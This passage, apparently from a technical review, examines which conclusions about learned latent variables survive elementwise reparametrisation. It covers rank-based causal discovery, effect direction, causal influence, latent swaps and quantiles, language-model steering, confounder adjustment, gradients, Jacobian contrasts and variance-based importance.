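A more efficient approach assumes a Gaussian copula, meaning that some increasing function of each latent would make them jointly Gaussian. *The Dual PC Algorithm and the Role of Gaussianity for Structure Learning* (2021) explains that partial correlations are then valid again once each variable is back on its Gaussian scale. We don't need to find that scale, because rank correlations determine the Gaussian correlations:

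1. Compute Spearman's rho for every pair of latents.
2. Convert each value to r = 2·sin(π·rho/6).
3. Compute partial correlations from the values of r.

In the example, this gives 0 whether the model learns W or W³. If we use the rank correlations without converting them, the result is about 0.012, which is the same in every model but slightly wrong.

Harris and Drton (2012), in *PC algorithm for Gaussian copula graphical models*, apply this idea to a standard method of causal discovery. The PC algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge when it finds a set of other variables, possibly empty, given which the pair is independent, and then orients as many of the remaining edges as it can. Harris and Drton prove that the rank-based version recovers the right result in large samples under a Gaussian copula, even with many variables. In their simulations,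 it matched the usual version on normal data and did considerably better on other data with a Gaussian copula. For undirected graphs, *Regularized rank-based estimation of high-dimensional nonparanormal graphical models* (2013) uses adjusted Spearman correlations to estimate the inverse of the correlation matrix. A zero in this inverse means that two variables are independent given all the others.

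Monotone maps of each latent don't change whether the latents have a Gaussian copula, so we can check the Gaussian copula assumption in the learned coordinates. When it fails, rank methods can give the same wrong graph in every model. Suppose X = W² + e_1 and Y = W² + e_2, where W is symmetric about 0. Then the rank correlation of W with both X and Y is 0, while X and Y correlate positively. The rank version of PC therefore deletes the true edges from W to X and Y and keeps a false edge between X and Y. Tests based on conditional mutual information avoid this error in principle, but they need more data.

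### What this gives for causal graphs

A causal graph has an arrow from each latent to the latents it affects directly, and no cycles. Two assumptions connect the graph to the data. Under the causal Markov condition, each latent is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. Faithfulness rules out any further conditional independences, such as those that arise when two effects cancel exactly.

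Under these assumptions, conditional independences determine some arrows and leave others open. The graphs V_1 → V_2 → V_3, V_1 ← V_2 ← V_3 and V_1 ← V_2 → V_3 all imply that V_1 and V_3 are independent given V_2. The graph V_1 → V_2 ← V_3 implies instead that V_1 and V_3 are independent overall, though they can be dependent given V_2. For example, if the size of the ball and the height of the lamp both affect the length of a shadow, size and height can be independent overall but dependent among photographs with equally long shadows. *Interaction Information for Causal Inference* (2017) calls two graphs Markov equivalent if every distribution compatible with one is compatible with the other. The first three graphs are Markov equivalent to each other but not to the fourth.

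Elementwise invertible maps preserve every conditional independence, so all models with the same latents up to such maps give the same Markov equivalence class, apart from the numbering of the latents. But a theorem must first show that the latents can be separated, and a single observational dataset isn't enough for that. For example, if V_2 = V_1 + N, a decoder that takes V_1 and N as inputs and adds them internally fits the data equally well. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that such a model has independent latents and a graph with no arrows.

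Changing environments can help. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, discuss methods that use the following test. For a smooth, positive density p, latents i and j are independent given all the others exactly when

∂² ln p(z)/∂z_i∂z_j = 0 everywhere.

A smooth elementwise map adds terms to ln p that each depend on only one latent, and taking the mixed derivative with respect to latents i and j removes them. The map also multiplies this derivative by slopes that are never zero, so a derivative of zero stays zero. But the zero condition is symmetric in i and j, and Ng and colleagues note that conditional independence information can reveal at most a Markov equivalence class.

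They recover all the arrows by also assuming that each latent is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that the environments vary enough. However, their theorem guarantees less about the latents, because a learned latent may mix a true latent with some of its direct causes. We can therefore know the full graph without recovering the latents up to an elementwise map.

With two distinct perfect interventions on each latent, von Kügelgen and colleagues recover the full causal graph up to relabelling. Their proof uses the fact that invertible maps of each coordinate preserve conditional independence. Suppose the true graph has an arrow from V_i to V_j but the learned graph lacks the corresponding arrow. In data from an intervention on V_i, which cuts V_i off from its own causes, the learned graph implies that the two corresponding learned latents are independent given the learned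 causes of the second. The true latents must then satisfy the same conditional independence, which contradicts faithfulness because V_i still affects V_j.

With only two latents, one observational dataset and one perfect intervention on each latent are enough to identify the causal graph, unless the mechanisms match in a finely tuned way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this case on 50 simulated processes, fitting a separate model for each choice of graph and intervention targets. The correct choice had the highest likelihood on held-out data in most cases. This is encouraging, but the latents followed linear Gaussian models and the observations had only two dimensions.

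### Additive noise and the direction of an arrow

Without interventions, researchers often infer the direction of an arrow from the form of the noise. In an additive-noise model, the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, V_2 = f(V_1) + N. Such a model usually fits in only one direction, which researchers take to be the causal one.

But Jørgensen and Hauberg (2020), in *Reparametrization Invariance for non-parametric Causal Discovery*, point out that after a nonlinear change of coordinate, the noise in an additive-noise model may no longer be additive. The problem comes from transforming the effect, since f can undo a transformation of the cause.

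Let V_2 = V_1 + N, where V_1 and N are independent standard normals. Since V_1 and V_2 are jointly Gaussian, V_1 = V_2/2 + N', where N' is independent of V_2. An additive-noise model therefore fits in both directions. If a model learns exp(V_2) instead of V_2, the forward equation becomes exp(V_2) = exp(V_1)·exp(N), and the spread of the effect grows with the cause. The noise in the backward equation is still additive, since V_1 equals half the logarithm of the learned latent plus N'.

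| Learned latents | Additive noise fits V_1 → V_2 | Additive noise fits V_2 → V_1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| V_1 and V_2 | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| V_1 and exp(V_2) | No | Yes | V_2 causes V_1 |
| exp(V_1) and V_2 | Yes | No | V_1 causes V_2 |
| exp(V_1) and exp(V_2) | No | No | No such model fits |

Two laboratories with equivalent models can thus reach opposite conclusions from the same photographs. Methods that assume linear effects are even more fragile. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) shows that the whole causal model can be determined when effects are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, but applying a nonlinear map to either the cause or the effect breaks the linearity.

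A post-nonlinear model allows an unknown invertible function g after the noise enters: V_2 = g(f(V_1) + N). This class is closed under elementwise maps. If the learned latents are h_1(V_1) and h_2(V_2), then

h_2(V_2) = h_2(g(f(h_1⁻¹(h_1(V_1))) + N)),

which has the same form, with h_2 ∘ g in place of g and f ∘ h_1⁻¹ in place of f. Whether a post-nonlinear model fits in a given direction is therefore the same for all equivalent models. In all four rows of the table it fits in both directions, so the answer is always "undecided", which is correct, because this distribution contains no information about direction.

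*On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model* (Zhang and Hyvärinen, 2012) shows that the model determines the causal direction between two variables in most cases, and lists all the exceptions. For more variables, Zhang and Hyvärinen fit the model to each graph in the Markov equivalence class and test whether each noise term is independent of the direct causes. We think the post-nonlinear model is the better choice for learned latents, although its extra function g makes it harder to fit.

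As another remedy, Jørgensen and Hauberg sort the inputs by the supposed cause and measure how much the supposed effect jumps between neighbours, which shows how much of its variance the cause leaves unexplained. They prefer the direction with the smaller unexplained share. They then repeat the comparison after many random invertible maps of both variables and report how often they prefer each direction. These frequencies show how sensitive the choice is to the coordinates, but they depend on which random maps we draw and on the coordinates we start from, so with learned latents it would be sensible to start from quantiles.

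### Testing observed variables against recovered components

The direction between two observed variables is a different problem, and here nonlinear ICA can help directly. Monti, Zhang and Hyvärinen (2019), in *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA*, assume that X_1 = f_1(N_1) and X_2 = f_2(X_1, N_2), where the noise terms N_1 and N_2 are independent. The noise need not be additive. The latents are now the noise terms themselves, and X_1 is independent of N_2, while the other three pairs of an observed variable and a noise term are dependent. The method, NonSENS, has three steps:

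1. Recover the two noise terms with time-contrastive learning, using data from at least three conditions in which their distributions differ.
2. Test each observed variable for independence from each recovered component, which makes four tests.
3. If exactly one test finds no dependence, conclude that the observed variable in that test is the cause.

Elementwise maps don't affect the result, as we saw from Xi and Bloem-Reddy. The numbering of the components doesn't affect it either, because the four tests cover every pairing. If time-contrastive learning recovers only the magnitude of a noise term, this can't create a dependence between X_1 and N_2, but in unusual cases it could hide one of the other three dependences.

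The guarantee also requires that no hidden variable affects both X_1 and X_2, and that the independence test can detect any kind of dependence. Monti and colleagues use a kernel test, which compares distances between inputs in each coordinate. An invertible map of each coordinate can change these distances, and therefore the chance that the test detects dependence, but it doesn't change whether the variables are independent.

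If we already know that one variable causes the other, we can compare two values of mutual information instead:

R = I(X_2; N_1) − I(X_1; N_2).

When X_1 is the cause, the second term is 0 and R is positive. Monti and colleagues derive R from a likelihood ratio, which they compute from entropies and slopes of the encoder. These terms all change when a coordinate is transformed, but their sum doesn't.

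In simulations, NonSENS found the cause more often than its competitors when the relationship was nonlinear, but every method got worse as the nonlinearity increased. With more than two variables, the number of tests grows quickly, so Monti and colleagues run the PC algorithm first and use NonSENS only for the edges it leaves undirected. They applied this to brain scans taken of one person on 84 days. They had no known graph to compare the result with, and some of the arrows in the inferred graph were anatomically impossible.

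### How strong is an arrow?

A graph shows which latents affect which, but not how strongly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues adapt a measure of strength that Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in *Quantifying causal influences* (2013). Think of the arrow from V_i to V_j as a wire that carries the value of V_i. We cut the wire and feed the open end with random values that have the same distribution as V_i but are independent of everything else. The mechanism of V_j becomes

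p_cut(v_j | other causes) = ∫ p(v_j | v_i, other causes)·p(v_i) dv_i.

The causal influence of V_i on V_j is the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution from the one after the cut. All other mechanisms cancel, which leaves

C(i → j) = E[ln(p(v_j | all causes) / p_cut(v_j | other causes))].

Janzing and colleagues illustrate cutting an arrow with the example of a vaccine. Older people may ask for it more often and benefit from it less. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving the same number of doses to people at random, regardless of their age or wishes.

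By Theorem 4.2 of von Kügelgen and colleagues, this number is the same for all models related by a smooth elementwise map and a relabelling of the graph. The slope of a map of the effect cancels from the ratio, as it does for mutual information. A map of V_i changes its density, but the integral averages over V_i, and a change of variables leaves that average unchanged. The other causes only determine which inputs we compare, as in the proof for conditional independence. The maps therefore don't change the ratio at any input, so they don't change the mean of its logarithm. *Asymptotic Causal Inference* (2021) defines causal influence with other φ-divergences (the f-divergences of the previous section) in place of KL, and the same cancellation applies to them.

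With only two latents, cutting the arrow makes them independent, so the causal influence equals their mutual information. In the example V_2 = V_1 + N with unit variances, V_2 has variance 2 overall and variance 1 once we know V_1. The influence is

½·ln(2/1) ≈ 0.347 nats,

or half a bit. It has this value in all four rows of the table above. The share of variance that V_1 explains, by contrast, is 50% for V_2 but only 27% for exp(V_2).

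When an effect has several causes, conditional mutual information can understate the strength of an arrow. Let V_3 = V_1 + V_2 + N, where V_1 and V_2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99. Once we know V_2, V_1 adds almost no information about V_3, so the conditional mutual information between V_1 and V_3 given V_2 is 0.01 nats. The causal influence of V_1 on V_3 is still 0.347 nats, because the correlation doesn't change how much randomising V_1 would disturb V_3. The two measures agree if the causes are independent.

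The larger value is harder to estimate. Janzing and colleagues suggest shuffling the values of the cause in the inputs to a fitted equation, recomputing the effect, and estimating the divergence between the original and shuffled data. But with a correlation of 0.99, shuffling creates many combinations of causes that rarely occur in the data, and for those the result depends on how the fitted equation extrapolates.

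Causal influence has no sign, so V_2 = −V_1 + N also gives 0.347 nats. It also does not measure the size of an effect in any unit, because V_2 = 10·V_1 + 10·N gives the same value. It can be large even when setting the cause leaves the overall distribution of the effect unchanged. Suppose X and Z are independent fair coin flips, and Y is 1 exactly when they differ. Setting X to 0 or 1 leaves Y a fair coin flip, but the influence of X on Y is 0.693 nats, because X determines Y once we know Z.

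It also covers only the direct arrow, so in the chain V_1 → V_2 → V_3 it leaves out the effect of V_1 on V_3 through V_2. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proposes a different measure of how much each variable contributes to a target, and describes the two measures as almost complementary.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest comparing causal influences between datasets to find changes in the underlying mechanisms. But the influence also depends on how much the cause varies. If the variance of V_1 rises from 1 to 4 while the equation V_2 = V_1 + N stays the same, the influence rises from 0.347 to 0.805 nats. To see whether the mechanism has changed, we can compare the distribution of V_2 among inputs with the same value of V_1 in both datasets, provided that the same encoder produced the latents for both datasets.

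## Changing a latent variable: swaps, shifts and gradients

To find out what a latent controls, researchers often change its value in one photograph, keep the other latents fixed and decode the result. The decoded image depends on how they choose the new value. Suppose the balls in a collection of photographs have diameters spread evenly between 1 and 5 cm, and we start from a photograph of a 2 cm ball. Three equivalent models learn the diameter z, its cube z³, and 5/z, which is smaller for larger balls. The table gives the diameter in centimetres of the ball in each model's decoded image after the change.

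| Change to the size latent | Model with z | Model with z³ | Model with 5/z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 3 | 3 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| Add 1 | 3 | 2.08 | 1.43 |
| Copy it from a photograph of a 4 cm ball | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Set it to its 90th percentile | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Set it to its median | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first row repeats the problem of the two laboratories that both set their size latent to 8.

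### Adding a constant

A shift looks safer, because it starts from the encoding of a real photograph. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that it usually isn't. Let h convert the first model's latent into the second's, and let both laboratories add δ. The first decodes z + δ. The second decodes h(z) + δ, which is the image that the first model draws at h⁻¹(h(z) + δ). The two images agree only if

h(z + δ) = h(z) + δ.

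If this holds for every z and δ, setting z = 0 gives h(δ) = h(0) + δ, so h only adds a constant. Shifts of every size are therefore safe only if the unknown map is a translation, which hardly any identifiability theorem guarantees.

The equation can hold for a single value of δ by coincidence. For example, h(z) = z + 0.1·sin(2πz) is increasing and satisfies it for δ = 1. But if the second laboratory adds 0.5 to its latent for an input with z = 0.25, the first model's latent has to increase by about 0.66 to produce the same image.

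If we know the latent up to az + b with a > 0, we can shift by a number of standard deviations instead, since the standard deviation is also multiplied by a. This doesn't help when h is curved, but the direction of the change is still the same in every photograph. Adding a positive amount enlarges the ball if h is increasing and shrinks it if h is decreasing. The lamp doesn't change in either case.

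### Copying a value from another input

Let two photographs have the latents z and z', and let z* be z with its i-th coordinate replaced by z'_i. The first model draws f(z*). In an equivalent model, the photographs have the latents

(h_1(z_1), …, h_n(z_n)) and (h_1(z'_1), …, h_n(z'_n)).

Copying the i-th coordinate from the second list into the first gives h_i(z'_i) in position i and h_j(z_j) in every other position j. This list is h(z*), where h applies each h_j to the j-th coordinate. The second model's decoder undoes h and then applies f, so it also outputs f(z*).

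The derivation requires only that each h_i is invertible, so swaps also work for reversed latents, latents with gaps and discrete latents with shuffled labels. If we know a ball's position only up to an invertible map of the plane, we can still swap both coordinates together, but we can't swap just one.

Conversely, if two models with matched numbering give the same image for every possible swap, the map between their latents is elementwise. Changing z_i in the first model must leave all the second model's other latents unchanged, so each of the second model's latents depends on only one latent of the first. Researchers who train a model twice can test for this using only the images, without the true latents.

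A swap can create a combination that never occurs in the data, such as a large ball under a dim lamp when large balls always appear under bright ones. Two models that match on all the data may then produce different images, unless a theorem shows that the decoder is also determined for new combinations, as Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues prove for additive decoders. A swap also differs from a causal intervention, which would change the latents that the swapped one affects. We can imitate an intervention by copying the value and sampling the affected latents from their learned mechanisms. Equivalent models give the same resulting distribution of images, for the same reason as before.

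### Setting a latent to a quantile

An input's quantile is the same in every model up to reversal, so setting a latent to a given quantile produces the same image in every model where that latent runs in the same direction. This explains the last two rows of the table, where the reversed model draws a ball at the 10th percentile instead of the 90th but produces the same image at the median.

A move between quantiles is also a good replacement for a shift. Moving a ball from the 40th to the 60th percentile has the same result in all models whose coordinate increases in the same direction, though the size of the step in centimetres depends on the reference population.

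### Latent traversals

Papers on generative models often show a latent traversal, a row of images decoded while one latent moves in equal steps. Suppose a row of five images covers the whole range of the ball's size. In the model that learns the diameter, the balls measure 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm. In the model that learns the cube of the diameter, the latent moves in equal steps from 1 to 125, and the balls measure 1, 3.17, 3.98, 4.55 and 5 cm. The uneven changes in the second row come entirely from the coordinate, but a reader might conclude from them that the latent has a sudden effect at the low end and little effect afterwards.

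A traversal still shows what the latent changes, what it leaves unchanged and the order of the images. If both laboratories place their steps at the same quantiles, they will show the same row of images, possibly in reverse. Quantiles also keep the traversal within the values that occur. A range such as −3 to 3 may extend beyond them, to values where the data don't determine what the decoder should output.

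### Steering language models

Researchers make similar changes inside language models. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, into a longer list of features, most of which are 0 for any given text. Its decoder converts the features back into activations. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) steer a language model by setting one feature to αM, where M is the feature's highest value in the training data.

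With α = 1, this copies the value M from the text that activates the feature most, so the result is the same under every increasing map of the feature. The main experiments use α = 5. If an equivalent model had learned the cube of the feature, the same intervention would set the cube to 5M³, which is about 1.71M on the original scale instead of 5M. If it had learned the square root, the result would be 25M. A coefficient other than 1 is therefore well defined only if we know the feature up to a positive factor, which requires a fixed zero point.

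Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) give conditions for a scale of nearly this kind in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. They treat the features at successive words as a time series. A general theorem then recovers the features up to an elementwise map, provided that

- the features have a smooth density that is positive everywhere;
- earlier features change this density in enough different ways;
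- dependences are sparse, so that no feature has a neighbour that is also linked to all its other neighbours;
- the learned model fits exactly and uses as few links as possible.

Song and colleagues also assume that activations are a linear function of the features. If two linear decoders produce the same activations from different features, the map between the features must also be linear. A map that is both linear and elementwise only multiplies each feature by a constant. The constant may be negative, so telling whether a feature increases or decreases still requires outside information.

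We don't think these conditions cover ordinary sparse autoencoders, because features that are exactly 0 for most texts don't have a smooth density, and a linear decoder with more features than activations isn't invertible. Song and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders aren't guaranteed to find unique features, and they defend linearity as an approximation to a nonlinear network.

Evidence also suggests that steering fails because each concept is spread over several features, which is a more basic problem than scale. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and found that most features tracked a single concept but each concept was spread over about ten features. They then steered the feature most correlated with each concept and divided the effect on that concept by the sum of the effects on the others. The average ratio for their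 autoencoders ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the unintended effects together were usually larger than the intended one. Copying a feature's value from another text would remove the arbitrary coefficient, but it would still change only one of the features that represent the concept.

A second method adds α·v to the activations, where the steering vector v is typically the average difference between activations for texts with and without some trait. The coefficient α has no meaning apart from the length of v, since doubling v and halving α changes nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour doesn't determine the direction of v either. For small changes, the effect on the output is αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. If Jw = 0 for some vector w, then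 v and v + w have the same effect. This leaves v much less determined than an unknown elementwise map would, because w can point along many features at once.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Adding random perpendicular vectors to v changed the scores for traits such as politeness by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average in two language models. But the added vectors had length 1, and the formula for v doesn't fix its length, so v may have been much longer. In one model, two sentiment vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) also gave similar scores. This could mean that many directions steer equally well, or that neither vector changed sentiment much at the strength tested.

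### Adjusting for a latent confounder

Some uses of a latent don't require us to change it at all. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients, and an encoder recovers the severity U of the disease from scans taken before treatment. To estimate the drug's effect, we compare treated and untreated patients of equal severity and average over the population:

P(Y(x) = y) = ∫ p(y | u, x)·p(u) du,

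where Y(x) is the outcome that a patient would have under treatment x. If the model learns h(U), conditioning on h(u) selects the same patients as conditioning on u, and each group makes up the same share of the population. The integral is therefore unchanged for any invertible h.

Miao, Hu and colleagues (2020) build on this in *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding*. They study cases where an unmeasured confounder U influences both the treatments (for example, many genes) and the outcome they may affect (obesity in mice). They assume, among other things, that the data determine the joint distribution of the treatments and U up to an invertible transformation h of U. They don't need to know h, because treatment is as good as random given U exactly when it is as good as random given h(U). They also need further information, such as a variable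 that affects the treatments but has no direct effect on the outcome.

Miao and colleagues also warn against computing the confounder U directly from the treatments. If U is a function of the treatments, some combinations of U and treatment can never occur, so we have no patients with those combinations to compare. The same problem arises with any encoder whose input is the treatment itself.

Adjusting for the learned severity requires a method flexible enough to handle its unknown scale. Linear regression is not flexible enough and can show an effect that doesn't exist, like the partial correlation in the earlier example with W³. Comparing patients within narrow quantile groups of the learned severity avoids most of this error.

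Matching has a milder version of the problem. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) estimate how far reporting practices distort figures such as a county's disaster losses. One set of latents describes the content of an event, and a separate score indicates whether the report is biased. They match each high-score case to the low-score cases nearest in content, and average the differences in reported loss. A nonlinear map of a coordinate changes which cases are nearest, so it can also change the estimate in a finite sample. As the sample grows, the matches become exact if similar cases exist everywhere.

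The direction of the bias score matters more. Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out that the score's scale and direction are arbitrary, and reversing it exchanges the two groups and changes the sign of the estimated bias. In their simulated tests they assume that the bias is not negative, but they don't assume this for real disaster losses, so the sign there has to come from outside knowledge.

### Effects on a latent outcome

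When the latent is the outcome, however, the sign of the average effect can depend on which coordinate the model learns. Suppose two patients would both have the value 4 without a drug, and 1 and 9 with it. The average effect is +1. If the model learns the square root of this value, the average effect is 0, and if it learns the natural logarithm, the average effect is −0.29. Both the square root and the logarithm increase with the original value, so knowing the direction of the latent doesn't tell us whether the drug helps on average.

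We can trust the sign of a difference in means if one distribution stochastically dominates the other, for example if the drug raises every patient's value, but the size of the difference is still arbitrary. We can instead report effects on quantiles, such as "the median treated patient would be at the 70th percentile of untreated patients", or the change in the share of patients above a threshold defined by a reference patient. Both can be estimated from randomised experiments.

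Economists face this problem when they model how a child's skills develop. Nobody observes skill directly, so researchers usually fix its zero point and unit by convention. Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, shows that such conventions can change predictions about policies. A convention is harmless only if the rest of the model can absorb any change of unit, and a popular equation for skill formation, the CES production function, can't. In one common form of it, next year's skill is

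(γ·S^r + (1 − γ)·I^r)^(1/r),

where S is current skill and I is parental investment. If S and I both equal 5, next year's skill is also 5, whatever γ and r are. Doubling the unit of next year's skill alone breaks this rule, so the equation already restricts the units, and a separate convention can contradict it. Freyberger finds that the usual conventions bias the estimates, and that changing the units of the observed test scores can then change which investments the model recommends. But he also shows that some parameters that matter for policy are determined without any such convention.

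### Gradients

A gradient measures the effect of a very small shift, so it inherits the dependence on scale. Let Y = g(Z_1, …, Z_n) be a number computed from the latents, such as the brightness of a pixel or the score of a classifier. If each h_i is smooth and its slope is never zero, the chain rule gives

∂Y/∂Ẑ_i = (∂Y/∂Z_i) / h_i′(Z_i).

A gradient of zero stays zero, so we can tell whether a small change in a latent affects Y at all. The gradient's sign stays the same at every input if h_i is increasing and flips at every input if h_i is decreasing. The statement "a larger ball raises the score in photograph A but lowers it in photograph B" may therefore be reversed in another model, but "the effect has opposite signs in A and B" is true in every model.

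Gradient size can't reliably rank latents by importance, because it depends on each latent's scale. If Y = 2Z_1 + Z_2, the first latent has the larger gradient, 2 against 1. If the model learns 10·Z_1 instead of Z_1, the gradients are 0.2 and 1, and the second latent seems more important. Mueller and colleagues also tried using gradients to choose which feature to steer, and any such choice depends on the features' scales. Multiplying each gradient by the latent's value removes the effect of changing the latent's unit, but not the effect of shifting its zero point or transforming it nonlinearly.

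Comparing the gradient of Y with respect to the same latent at different inputs is also unreliable. If Y = Z_1², the gradient rises from 2 at Z_1 = 1 to 4 at Z_1 = 2. If the model learns Z_1³ instead of Z_1, the gradient with respect to the learned latent falls from 0.67 to 0.33 between the same two inputs. The data therefore don't support a claim that Y is more sensitive to the latent at high values.

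We can repair gradients by dividing by the latent's density. The density at an input is also divided by |h_i′|, so the slope cancels:

(∂Y/∂Ẑ_i) / p̂_i = ±(∂Y/∂Z_i) / p_i.

Here p_i and p̂_i are the densities of the true and learned latents. This ratio is the gradient with respect to the quantile. If Z_1 and Z_2 are standard normal in the example Y = 2Z_1 + Z_2, one percentile point near the median changes Y by about 0.050 for the first latent and 0.025 for the second, in every equivalent model. The ratio becomes very large in the tails, where one percentile point spans a wide range of latent values. A finite comparison is often easier to interpret. Moving a latent from its lower to its upper quartile changes Y by 2.70 for the first latent and 1.35 for the second, apart from the sign.

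Gradients averaged over many inputs still depend on the latent's scale. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) reviews importance measures of this kind, including the average squared gradient proposed by Sobol' and Kucherenko. In the example, the average squared gradient is 4 for Z_1 but 0.04 for 10·Z_1. If we first convert the latents to quantiles, equivalent models give the same averages whenever those averages exist. For normal latents, though, the long tails make the average squared gradient infinite in this example.

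### The decoder's Jacobian

When Y is each observed variable in turn, the gradients form the rows of the decoder's Jacobian, which has one column for each latent. An elementwise map divides the i-th column by h_i′, so the column's direction is preserved up to sign, but its length is not.

So we can compare how strongly a small change in one latent affects different pixels. If a small change in the ball's size affects the centre of the picture three times as strongly as the corner, this is true in all equivalent models. We can't compare different latents this way, even at a single pixel, so we can't say that the picture responds more strongly to size than to the lamp. However, the total length of the path that an image follows between two given values of a latent doesn't depend on h_i.

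The positions of the zeros also stay the same, which is why Zheng, Ng and Zhang could use sparsity to identify latents without fixing their scales. The angle between two columns stays the same too, except that reversing one of the two latents turns a 60-degree angle into a 120-degree one. Right angles are unchanged even then.

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) use these angles in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* to rule out some false solutions of nonlinear ICA. They start from the idea that nature doesn't tune the influences of different latents to each other. When several people talk at a party, for example, their positions in the room aren't arranged to suit one another's effects on the microphones. Gresele and colleagues express this as a requirement that the columns of the Jacobian be at right angles, and measure violations at each input by

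c = Σ_i ln‖∂f/∂z_i‖ − ln|det J|.

The first term is the logarithm of the volume of a box whose sides have the lengths of the columns. The second is the logarithm of the volume that the columns span, so c is 0 when the columns are all perpendicular to each other and positive otherwise.

An elementwise map subtracts Σ_i ln|h_i′| from both terms of c, so c doesn't change. For example, if the columns are (2, 0) and (3, 4), their lengths are 2 and 5, the determinant is 8, and c = ln(10/8) ≈ 0.223. If the slopes of h_1 and h_2 are 10 and 0.5, the columns become (0.2, 0) and (6, 8), with lengths 0.2 and 10 and determinant 1.6, and c = ln(2/1.6) ≈ 0.223 again. Averaging c over all inputs gives the paper's global contrast, which is also the same for all equivalent models.

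Gresele and colleagues contrast this with an older criterion, which checks whether the latents' distribution is tuned to the decoder. It compares the average of ln|det J| under that distribution with its average under a uniform distribution. Converting the latents to independent uniform variables makes the two averages equal, whether or not the result separates the true latents, so the criterion can't exclude the Darmois construction.

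Gresele and colleagues prove that if at least two observed variables depend on each other, every Darmois solution has a positive value of the new contrast, so the contrast can distinguish these solutions from a true one whose contrast is 0. In an experiment with 1,000 random decoders for two latents, each with a true contrast of 0, the learned Darmois solutions all had contrasts clearly above 0. Adding the contrast as a penalty during training also brought the learned latents closer to the true ones.

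This doesn't prove identifiability in general, and the paper gives an exception. The Jacobian of the map from polar coordinates (r, θ) to (r·cos θ, r·sin θ) has columns (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r·sin θ, r·cos θ), which are perpendicular. The Jacobian of a decoder that outputs two Cartesian coordinates also has perpendicular columns. If those coordinates are independent Gaussians of equal variance, then r and θ are also independent, and both models fit with a contrast of 0. The method also assumes that the true decoder's Jacobian has perpendicular columns, which may not hold for many real processes.

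### Shares of variance

If we want to rank latents by their overall importance for Y, we can ask how much of the variance of Y each one explains:

S_i = Var(E[Y | Z_i]) / Var(Y).

The first-order Sobol' index S_i is the share of the variance of Y explained by its conditional mean given Z_i. Conditioning on the learned latent Ẑ_i = h_i(Z_i) is the same as conditioning on Z_i when h_i is invertible, so the conditional mean at each input, and therefore S_i, does not change. In the example Y = 2Z_1 + Z_2, with independent standard normal latents, the shares are 80% and 20%. They stay the same if the model learns 10·Z_1, although the gradient is then larger for the second latent. To estimate S_i, we can group inputs by quantiles of Ẑ_i and compare the average of Y between the groups. The share explained by a linear fit on Ẑ_i would depend on h_i.

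S_i can miss a latent that matters only in combination with another. If Y = Z_1·Z_2 and the latents are independent with mean 0, S_1 and S_2 are both 0. The total index, E[Var(Y | all latents except Z_i)]/Var(Y), includes such joint effects and equals 1 for each latent here. The map leaves it unchanged for the same reason as S_i.

Dependence between latents makes it harder to divide the variance among them. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, add the inputs (here, the latents) one at a time and record how much each raises the explained variance. An input's share is its average increase over all possible orders. The shares are never negative and add up to the total variance. Owen and Prieur prove that invertible transformations of the individual inputs don't change the shares.

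Owen and Prieur's most extreme example is Y = 10⁶·X_1 + X_2, where X_1 always equals 10⁶·X_2. The two gradients differ by a factor of a million, yet both variables get the same share. Owen and Prieur consider this reasonable because either variable alone determines Y.

But the same rule also assigns variance to variables that the function doesn't use. If Y = Z_1, and Z_1 and Z_2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, Z_2 gets 32% of the variance. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls this undesirable. We think it depends on the purpose. Z_2 is useful for predicting Y when Z_1 is missing. But to find out which latents a classifier uses, we should first check whether its gradient with respect to Z_2 is zero everywhere. The result of this check is also unchanged by the map, and in this example it rules out Z_2.

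Shares of variance also depend on the population. If the variance of Z_2 rises from 1 to 4 in the first example, the shares become 50% each even though the function hasn't changed. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) studies how sensitive the indices are to changes in the inputs' distributions. An elementwise map doesn't cause this problem, because it changes the distribution and the function together.

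Finally, shares of variance require Y to have a known scale. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) points out that variance-based indices stay the same only under changes of unit and zero point in the output, and proposes indices based on f-divergences that stay the same under smooth invertible maps of both inputs and output. We can therefore use shares of variance when Y is a classifier's score or a pixel's brightness, but we need a measure such as mutual information when Y is another learned latent.

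## Sums, trade-offs and interactions between latents

Analysts often add several latents together to get one score. Suppose input A has the values 1 and 8 on two latents, and input B has 4 and 4. The sums are 9 and 8, so A ranks first. An equivalent model may learn the base-2 logarithms of these values instead, which are 0 and 3 for A and 2 and 2 for B. The sums are now 3 and 4, so B ranks first. B is higher on the first latent and A is higher on the second in both models, but this doesn't determine which difference outweighs the other.

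If input A is higher than input B on every latent, A has the higher sum under all increasing maps, and we say that A dominates B. Identifying dominance requires knowing the direction of every latent, because if A dominates B on two latents, reversing one leaves each input higher on one latent.

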